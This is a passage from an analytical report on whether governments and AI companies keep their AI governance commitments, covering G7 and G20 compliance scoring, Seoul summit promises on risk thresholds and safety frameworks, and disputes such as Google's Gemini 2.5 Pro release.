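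Rapson and Kirton's method may make this worse, because they appear to count partial compliance as failure. If the G20's average score is about 71 percent and members fully met 54 percent of commitments, roughly a third of all ratings must be partial compliance. A government slightly behind a numerical target then counts the same as one that did nothing.

Scorers sometimes interpret vague commitments strictly. In 2011 the G8 said it would "strive to maintain our efforts" on aid, which had grown by 8.1 percent the year before. Under the scoring manual, this counts as a promise by each member to raise aid by another 8.1 percent. This strict reading was possible only because aid is measured in dollars. "Shared understanding" of AI has no comparable figure, so a scorer would have little choice but to be lenient.

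Researchers could test this bias directly with fairly little effort. They could give two teams the same evidence of what governments did, but remove the date and number from one team's copy of the commitment. Any difference in the scores would then come from the wording.

The regressions also leave out the vaguest text, because Toronto's coders remove it before scoring. The coders would have removed many sentences in AI declarations.

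### Firm verbs and ambitious promises

Of the features covered here, firm verbs are the most consistently associated with higher compliance. The association appears in both G20 regressions. Kokotsis reports 86 percent compliance for firmly worded G7 energy commitments and 81 percent for weakly worded ones, and Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021) found slightly higher compliance with firmly worded G7 climate commitments.

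Kirton and Rapson recommend firm verbs because they think strong language could create a shared sense of urgency, but they advise caution about cause and effect. Selection is an equally good explanation for the link between firm verbs and compliance. Officials may write "will" when the money is already in the budget and "support" when it isn't, in which case changing the verb would not improve compliance.

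The most striking claim about verbs has the weakest support. In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, Kirton (2026) treats a firm verb as a sign of ambition and reports 78 percent compliance with the ambitious commitments from the G7's 2025 summit, but only 35 percent with the others. The second figure is so low because his formula halves the scores of unambitious commitments, so they can't exceed 50 percent. Without the halving, they averaged about 70 percent.

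The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives individual scores, which allow a slightly more exact answer. Kirton's rules and his subject averages are enough to work out which commitments were in which group, and the unambitious ones averaged 71 percent.

The remaining gap of about seven points depends on a single commitment. The leaders' promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 25 percent. Under Kirton's rules, "develop a roadmap" counts as unambitious, although this roadmap was supposed to set minimum criteria for those markets and involve a long list of partners. Without that commitment, the unambitious commitments also averaged 78 percent.

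Kirton also reports unadjusted figures for the G7's 1996 summit. The scores he lists for individual commitments do average 78 percent for the 12 ambitious ones and 60 percent for the nine others, but the average for all 21 is 70 percent, not the 72 he gives. The table shows all three sets of scores without halving them.

| Scores | Ambitious | Unambitious | Unambitious, without the lowest scores |
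|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 summit | 78% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 summit, interim | 78% | 71% | 78% |
| 2025 summit, final | 84% | 74% | 80% |

For 1996, the last column leaves out two commitments that scored 25 percent, one on UN resolutions about Iraq and Libya and the other on funding for an energy project in Korea. For 2025, it leaves out the minerals roadmap. These exclusions show how much one or two commitments can affect the gap, but they don't give a fair estimate of it, because they remove low scores from only one group. Even with all 21 commitments included, a gap as large as the one in 1996 would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if verbs made no difference.

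A commitment's verb is also a doubtful measure of its ambition. Kirton classes 14 of the 15 commitments from the first summit, in 1975, as ambitious. One of those 14 is that the industrial democracies were "determined to overcome high unemployment", with no figure, date or policy.

Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, used a different measure and found the opposite. She rated a commitment as more ambitious if it stated both an action and the result that the action should achieve. In a sample of 108 G7 commitments from six summits, compliance fell as ambition rose, with a correlation of −0.78. But she describes comparing the average scores of each summit, which leaves only six data points. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so this one falls just short.

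Burton's measure is closer to specificity than Kirton's because it depends on a commitment's content rather than its verb. The two results can therefore both be right. Governments may comply more with firmly worded promises and less with promises that spell out what they should do and achieve. Neither measure accounts for what governments would have done anyway, so neither can show which kind of promise changed their behavior more.

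## How governments have scored on their AI commitments

Kirton reports that G7 members averaged 92 percent compliance with the four AI commitments that the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group assessed from the 2018 to 2023 summits, compared with an all-time average of 78 percent across all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The strength of that conclusion depends on which commitments the group chose to assess.

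The table adds the 2024 score from Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) and two scores from 2025. The last column shows the average score across all the commitments that Toronto scored from the same summit. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give these averages from 2021 onwards.

| Summit | AI promise | Score | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote reskilling programmes for new jobs | 75% | – |
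| 2019 | "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% | – |
| 2021 | "aim to rally all partners" around a "human centric approach" | 94% | 90% |
| 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima process | 100% | 96% |
| 2024 | Work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work | 94% | 92% |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% | 80% |
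| 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems | 88% | 80% |

The seven scores average 91 percent, so the newer results change little. The 78 percent figure is a poor comparison, though, because G7 governments have recently scored well on nearly everything. The AI promises scored only two to eight points higher than other promises from the same summit. Each score is the average of eight ratings, one for each G7 country and one for the EU. Changing one rating from full to partial compliance lowers the score by six points, so a different judgment about one government could erase much of that lead.

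The seven commitments are also a small and fairly undemanding sample of the more than 100 that G7 leaders made on AI from 2018 to 2025. None of them requires a government to test, limit or supervise an AI model. Most of the 2018 commitments dealt with AI's risks, but the one that Toronto scored is about retraining workers, and its text doesn't mention AI. It has the lowest score of the seven and is the only one of the first four that calls for domestic programmes. A government could hardly fail to "continue to explore ways to advance our work", as another of the four promises.

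### Why the same group also reports 74 percent

In the *G7 France* book of briefings, Nancy Scott, a legal adviser to the Toronto group, gives an average score of 74 percent for a broader category that covers AI, quantum technology and digital policy. The category contains 22 commitments and goes back to 2000, long before G7 leaders promised anything on AI. Scott's average and Kirton's can both be right, because they cover different sets of commitments. If Kirton's four AI commitments are among the 22, the other 18 averaged about 70 percent.

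Scott's figures are inconsistent, however. She gives 72 percent as the lowest score for any summit, and scores of 100, 97 and 94 percent for 2000, 2023 and 2024. Even if each of those three summits had only one commitment, the other 19 commitments would have to average about 70 percent for the overall average to be 74. That is below her minimum, so either the average or the minimum must be wrong.

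In June 2026, Kirton (2026) relabeled the 74 percent figure in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* as the score for the G7's AI and quantum commitments. Six months earlier, he had reported 92 percent for AI alone. He also gave 91 percent for the 2025 digital commitments. This figure does match the published scores, but only two of the six commitments it covers are about AI.

### What earned full marks

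The G20's highest score on an AI commitment is 100 percent, which all 20 members received for their 2023 promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance. The rule that Raina and Batra wrote for scoring this promise was lenient.

Members had to both discuss governance and cooperate to get full marks, but Raina and Batra treated discussing governance as a kind of cooperation, so a single action could meet both requirements. Taking part in an international organisation could count as cooperation, and so could "verbal reference affirmation", which presumably means that officials said they supported the aim.

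The evidence for Argentina shows how this worked. In September 2023, Argentina helped organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI with a regional telecommunications commission. The next month it hosted a conference on AI and "digital sovereignty", and in May 2024 it joined a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. These activities are genuine but modest. The list also includes the UN General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024. All UN members adopted it by consensus, which requires only that no member objects, so any of them could have cited it.

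The 20 members with identical scores include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. Kirton describes the American approach to AI as market-driven self-regulation, the European one as heavy regulation to protect individual rights, and the Chinese one as centralised state control. These differences did not affect the scores because the promise was to discuss AI, and all of these governments did. They had many opportunities during the thirteen months that Raina and Batra assessed, which included the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

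A score of 100 percent here means that scorers found some relevant activity by every member. It can't show that the members' policies became more alike, or that the members would not have acted without the commitment. It is also useless for comparing governments, since they all have the same score.

The rule for the G7's 2024 promise on AI and work was stricter. Rudolph and MacKellar required at least four "strong actions" for full marks, and they classed attending a meeting or expressing support as weak. France fell short and got partial marks. But strong actions included teaching children about AI, funding research on the future of work, and working with companies to create opportunities. A rich country with separate ministries for education, labour and industry would probably do four such things in eleven months even without the promise. The scorers counted what governments did, and no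 member had to show that workplaces had become more inclusive.

### Promises with dates

A promise to produce something by a given date can be tested more simply, by looking for the thing. The table follows six promises that had some kind of date: two from the G7, two from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and two from the UN resolution of August 2025.

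| Promise | Due | What appeared | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2023: "establish the Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI | End of 2023 | The process and a code of conduct for developers | Code on 30 October 2023 |
| Seoul, 2024: "look forward to the final publication" of a scientific report on AI safety | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | The International AI Safety Report | January 2025 |
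| Seoul, 2024: "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | A survey and a panel session, but no agreed thresholds | – |
| G7, 2025: "delivering a workplan on AI and energy" | End of 2025 | A workplan | 30–31 October 2025 |
| UN, 2025: a yearly report from the Scientific Panel | First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | A preliminary report | 1 July 2026 |
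| UN, 2025: hold the first Global Dialogue in Geneva | 2026 | A two-day meeting | 6–7 July 2026 |

Five of the six arrived on time, although what arrived was sometimes more and sometimes less than a reader might have expected.

The Hiroshima process produced more than G7 leaders had asked for. They had asked their ministers only to set up a working group and hold discussions with the OECD and another international body, but five months later the G7 also had a code of conduct. Toronto gave the process 100 percent, the same as the promise to continue exploring, so the scores don't reflect the extra work.

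The energy workplan came out two months early, at a meeting of energy and environment ministers in Toronto. Kirton counts 1,197 words and 21 new commitments in it. Publishing the workplan kept the leaders' promise, but whether members kept the new commitments would have to be scored separately.

The UN Panel met its deadline by producing a smaller report. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March, when they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. That left four months before the Dialogue at which they had to present their "inaugural annual report". On 1 July they released what the UN (2026) called a "Preliminary Report", and said the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027.

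A strict scorer might call the preliminary report partial compliance, but it covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights, and warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel might have written a fuller report with a later deadline, but governments would then have had no report when they met in Geneva.

Governments held the Dialogue in Geneva on schedule. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries, while *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) gives 170 countries. The written result was a summary by the co-chairs, which CADE's title suggests took a while to appear. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI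 Governance*, is that AI holds significant promise but also has wide-ranging social and economic implications, which few governments would have disputed before the meeting.

### What became of the undated promises

Governments also made promises at Bletchley and Seoul about managing AI's risks, mostly without dates. At Bletchley they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop policies based on them. The work on scientific understanding led to the safety report, which RUSI counts among the summit's achievements. The policies are almost impossible to trace because each country could adopt whatever it considered appropriate, and nobody was responsible for listing them.

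In Seoul, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They set no date and didn't say what promoting would involve. Two years later, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied outside the EU legally required such evaluations. A minister could reasonably argue that this is consistent with the Seoul wording, which mentions promoting evaluations but not requiring them.

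Shared risk thresholds were the most ambitious item on the Seoul agenda, and the only one of these promises with even a loose deadline. Between August and October 2024, the OECD consulted the public and surveyed 166 experts about such thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published the next summer, reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

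On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI safety institute held a two-hour official side event on thresholds for frontier AI. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. The speakers came from companies, regulators and research groups, and the two panels covered whether to have thresholds and how to set them. The agenda had no slot for governments to present proposals.

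American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some participants in the discussion doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for AI, because models keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

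Deciding what to measure was also difficult. Developers usually set thresholds for capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because they can test for these. The public cares about risk, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Several participants said that translating capabilities into risk was a problem, since it requires assumptions about who would misuse the model and what else would stop them.

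The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They wrote that the session had "started this urgent process", although nine months earlier the ministers had planned for proposals to be ready by then.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes a marked shift in the Paris summit's priorities from safety to "action", meaning getting people to use AI. The closing statement left out thresholds, and the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion piece, criticizes the lack of clearer ones.

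Governments have not agreed on a threshold since. In September 2026 Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who had led the UN Dialogue's work on safe AI, were still arguing that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds". In December, two and a half years after Seoul, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, and added that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

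### Whether the dates made the difference

The Seoul statement allows something close to a controlled comparison. Ministers covered the safety report and the thresholds in consecutive paragraphs, with the same signatories and the same due date. The wording on thresholds was, if anything, firmer, since ministers "plan" to identify them but only "look forward to" the report. The report came out less than two weeks before the summit, but the thresholds never appeared. The shared due date can't explain that difference.

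The report could be finished whether or not governments agreed with each other, because a panel of scientists was writing it and had already published an interim version. But setting the thresholds required 27 governments and the EU, in consultation with companies, to agree on what level of danger counts as severe.

Delivering the report also had limited consequences. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford complains that the hosts pushed it into a side event and then ignored it. A report is a fairly safe thing for a government to promise, because the government can welcome it and do nothing about its contents.

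Procedural commitments can score as poorly as those about conduct. The G7's promise of a roadmap for critical minerals markets was procedural and had no date, and its final score of 31 percent was the lowest of the 20 commitments that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed. No member got full marks. Ministers did issue a text on these markets at the same Toronto meeting that produced the energy workplan, so the scorers probably wanted each government to do more than contribute to a joint document.

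Like the Seoul plan, the roadmap was on its face a promise to write a document, but both involved decisions that could restrict someone. The roadmap was supposed to set minimum criteria, which have to exclude some producers' minerals, and the Seoul plan concerned risk thresholds, which might one day stop a developer's model. A workplan on AI and energy, by contrast, can contain almost anything. Governments seem to deliver documents on time when they can finish them without settling a disagreement over whom to restrict, and this matters more than whether the commitment is labelled procedural.

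Setting a date probably affects when a commitment is met. The Panel might easily have taken a year over its first report if the Dialogue had not been scheduled for July. But governments have also delivered without a date, as they did with the network of AI safety institutes. They also consider what officials can finish when they choose dates. Most of the deliveries in the table coincided with a meeting that was already scheduled or soon would be.

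None of these AI texts contains a promise by governments to change their own conduct by a set date, for instance to require tests before release from 1 January 2027. So nobody can tell from this evidence whether a deadline would help governments keep the hardest promises or would be missed.

### Who keeps track

Volunteers at the University of Toronto are the only group that regularly scores governments on their AI promises. They score promises made at G7 and G20 summits, but not those made at the AI summits, which include the promises on risk thresholds and model evaluations.

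*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published before the Paris summit by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It called for progress updates on the companies' safety frameworks, the safety report and the network of institutes, but not on the thresholds.

The series still has nobody to provide such updates. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in July that it still relied on an ad hoc secretariat, although countries had already offered to host summits until 2028. They recommend a more durable secretariat. That would at least give people a permanent body to ask what happened to the previous year's promises.

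The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, it promised in a post, *Building Momentum*, to track "past and future commitments" from the summits and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". The promise is clear about who will do what, but includes no date for publishing anything. The same post did give a starting date, spring 2026, for regular video calls to prepare for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The organisation does not appear to have published a tracker by early December.

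A tracker that scores the Seoul ministers' promise will have to decide, as Toronto's scorers do every year, whether to count activity or results. The ministers planned to "collaborate" with the "ambition" of developing proposals "for consideration". The tracker could mark that promise as kept on the basis of the survey and the session outside Paris, or as broken if it required thresholds.

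## Scorecards: did companies do what they promised?

More groups grade AI companies than grade governments, and both must choose whether to count activity or results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on what each had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024. On average, the companies had published evidence for 53 percent of what they had promised.

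The White House text lists eight commitments but no test for success, so the researchers used excerpts from it to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Red-teaming, for instance, became three questions: whether a company tests its own models, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover every type of risk on the White House's list. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed it had met an indicator, and 0 otherwise.

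Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. If each answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was roughly 0.51, a middling result. They settled their disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

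OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45.

### Whether specific wording scored higher

The table gives the average score for each commitment. In the last column, which is not from Wang and colleagues, "fairly" specific means that a commitment names products or practices an observer could recognise, and "vague" means that it mostly promises support or effort. None of the eight commitments includes a quantity or a calendar deadline.

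| Commitment | Average score | Wording | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated content | 92% | "develop robust mechanisms" to mark audio and images | Fairly |
| Public reporting | 64% | "Publicly report" capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Fairly |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | "commit generally to empowering" safety teams, among other things | Vague |
| Information sharing | 53% | "Work toward information sharing" | Vague |
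| Red-teaming | 35% | Test models for a list of named risks | Fairly |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | "Support" research, training and public understanding | Vague |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Set up "bounties systems, contests, or prizes" | Fairly |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% | Limit access to staff who need it, and detect insider threats | Fairly |

The five more specific commitments average about 50 percent and the three vague ones about 48, so wording makes almost no difference here.

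The scoring makes this comparison unreliable. Half of the companies had no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to label, yet nearly all of them got full marks for labelling. Among the eight companies that had such models, the average labelling score was 84 percent. Leaving labelling out would lower the overall average from 53 percent to about 47. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives what appears to be the same ranking, with labelling as the commitment that companies kept best.

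The other problem is that vagueness raises a commitment's score. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what would count as "protecting children", so they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Toronto's scorers were similarly lenient with the G20's vague promise on AI governance.

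The average score for model weights is either 23 or 17 percent because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The results table gives Palantir full marks, which produces an average of 23 percent, but the text lists it among 11 companies with zero. The abstract gives 17 percent, which is the average if Palantir scores zero.

Whether companies keep a commitment seems to depend more on what they have to disclose than on how precisely the commitment describes it. Under the commitment on public reporting, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations, though the two indicators are about equally specific. Companies want customers to know what their models can do, so they would probably report it without a promise, but a safety evaluation costs money and may turn up something embarrassing.

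### What a zero means

A zero means only that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that secures its model weights but publishes nothing about how it does so gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected.

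This confound is most serious for model weights, because publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues reply that each practice they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much risk. Anthropic, for example, said it had a programme to detect insider threats.

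Companies scored low on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight got zero. Salesforce was one of them because it doesn't specify that its reward programme covers its AI systems. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low score, since a company that offers a reward has to publicise it to attract reports.

The scores can also be too high, because the researchers used only the companies' own documents. A company could earn a point by describing a practice that it carried out badly or had since dropped. On the scale of checking, the scores are an outsider's judgment (level 3) based on level 1 evidence.

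Asking companies directly could reveal practices they hadn't published. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she also found more evidence of red-teaming and labelling than of information sharing or public reporting. But companies also choose what to tell a journalist.

### The Seoul deadline

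One promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 avoids this confound because a company could keep it only by publishing a document. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The table shows what the 16 original signatories did. The last two rows follow METR's list as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
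| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 16 therefore had at least a draft on time. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline.

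Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models give a framework to the AI Office. That could satisfy a regulator, but in Seoul Mistral promised to publish its framework.

The deadline seems to have affected when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed in Seoul, Google by only a few days. Of the other seven that published in time, six companies from three countries did so in the first ten days of February 2025, about nine months after making the promise. The deadline may have sped some of them up or given others an excuse to wait.

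The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The same number had published no framework for severe risks, so an F probably meant there was nothing to grade. The group found that ten of the 16 had not fully kept the promise, so at least four companies, including Meta and xAI, had published something that fell short.

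### Grading the frameworks

Whether a company published a framework is easy to check. The Seoul text also required thresholds for intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Few of the frameworks come close to setting thresholds that can be assessed this way.

The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), grades all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score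 higher than phrases such as "we may consider", so the grades partly measure how binding and specific the promises are.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 percent overall, but only 28 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions for what qualifies.

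Most signatories met the Seoul promise's deadline but did much less well on the part that required judgment about content. An outsider can count the documents published by the deadline, but nobody had specified how precise a threshold had to be.

xAI's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed the limits, but the sequence is what one would expect if companies readily accept thresholds until a model reaches them.

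The Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks as part of its index. In the 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. The table compares the grades from the last two editions with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that all three cover. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
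|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Anthropic's grade went up between the two editions, even though in February 2026 the company dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors did. The reviewers considered its new framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and outside review of its risk reports. One reviewer also wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgments can be right, because a company can describe its procedures in more detail while weakening its most important promise, and a single letter grade doesn't distinguish between these changes.

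The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits.

Such grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By November 2026 the company had reached version 3.4, its fifth version since February, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

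### A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies' promises about outside testing and public reporting have no deadlines, and a dispute over one of Google's models shows the problem this causes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a short document on how a developer built and tested a model. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

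Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. In the same article, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, pointed out that companies had promised such reports to the White House in 2023 and again under the G7's code.

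In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. The letter's main complaints are that Google published no safety evaluation when it released a model, that the later model card had no real detail on outside tests, and that the company refused to confirm whether a government had taken part in them.

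A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said the company's models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

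Google has a reasonable defence on outside testing, based on the wording. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but they only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text doesn't rule out an outside test that starts after release, though such a test can't serve its main purpose, which is to influence the decision to release.

Whether Google kept its promise on public reporting depends on when it deployed the model. Google labelled the March version experimental, and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version. The parliamentarians reply that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. Their reading is more natural, but even if it is correct, the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after deployment.

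The parliamentarians' strongest argument is about who took part in the tests. The companies promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks. When reporters asked Google, it refused to say, and the statement that named the British institute came five months after release. But this promise has no deadline either, so Google can argue that it was at worst late.

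The letter asks Google to define deployment, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when. The Seoul commitments left out these details. With them, anyone could have checked within days of the release whether Google had kept its promise.

In July, a member of parliament asked the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its institute was in discussions with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

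OpenAI and xAI have faced similar disputes. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. This defence was about which models the promise covered, whereas Google's was about timing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results.

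### Nine companies and three promises

Nine of the original Seoul signatories also signed the White House commitments. The table below compares how they treated one promise with a deadline and two without. The first column shows whether each company had published a framework by February 2025. The other two use Wang and colleagues' scores for outside red-teaming and published safety evaluations, as of December 2024.

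| Company | Framework by the deadline | Evidence of outside testing | Published safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | No | No | No |
| Inflection AI | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

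Companies kept the dated promise more often, by a margin of two companies out of nine. Comparing the same companies across all three promises removes some of the selection problem, but the promises aren't equally hard to keep. Writing a framework takes a small team a few months, while outside testing requires a company to let outsiders examine a model before launch. The framework was also due only once. A company has to keep the other two promises again with each major release, as Google's case shows.

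The Mistral and Google cases differ more clearly in what outsiders can establish. Nobody disputes that Mistral missed the framework deadline, while Google and its critics still disagree about whether Google broke any promise.

### What companies told the OECD

Companies can also report on themselves through the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese firms Fujitsu and NTT are among those that have done so, according to the OECD (2025). All seven had pledged in February 2025 to take part. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had not filed by June 2026, although Meta and Mistral had sat on the OECD task force that informed the questionnaire's design.

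The number of filings hardly grew after the first round. Observatorio Global UDLAP counted 24 by late 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counted 25 on 4 May 2026. The OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting form that June, and IT-Online reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The number of reports submitted for the next review will be a better guide to participation than these pledges. The deadline for those reports was 1 September 2026, according to the OECD (2026).

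The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined 20 of the first filings. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing (also called red-teaming) and using AI tools to study how models behave. The organisations' methods for identifying risks varied as much as the risks that concerned them.

These findings describe only what companies wrote. The analysts had no access to the models or to the companies' internal records, and only organisations willing to answer filed reports. Letting each organisation describe its work in its own words makes it easier for different kinds of organisation to take part, but makes their answers harder to compare. For example, "we conduct extensive adversarial testing" could describe a week of work or a year of it.

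It is too early to score the newest company texts in the same way. The statistics on AI use that companies promised in New Delhi are not due until the next summit, in 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 has no due dates, so a company that hasn't hired an outside auditor can say it is still looking for one. The Future of Life Institute's index covers the Seoul commitments, the OECD filings and the EU code, but it has no indicator for the New Delhi commitments, and its evidence collection ended before the accord existed.

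### Who writes the criteria

When a promise is vague, whoever scores it has to decide what counts as keeping it, and companies can fairly object that they never agreed to that standard. The White House text doesn't say how much outside red-teaming is enough, so Wang and colleagues had to decide that themselves. SaferAI went further and judged frameworks against what it calls an aspirational benchmark. Cohere's score of 8 percent shows how close its framework comes to that benchmark, not what share of its promises the company kept.

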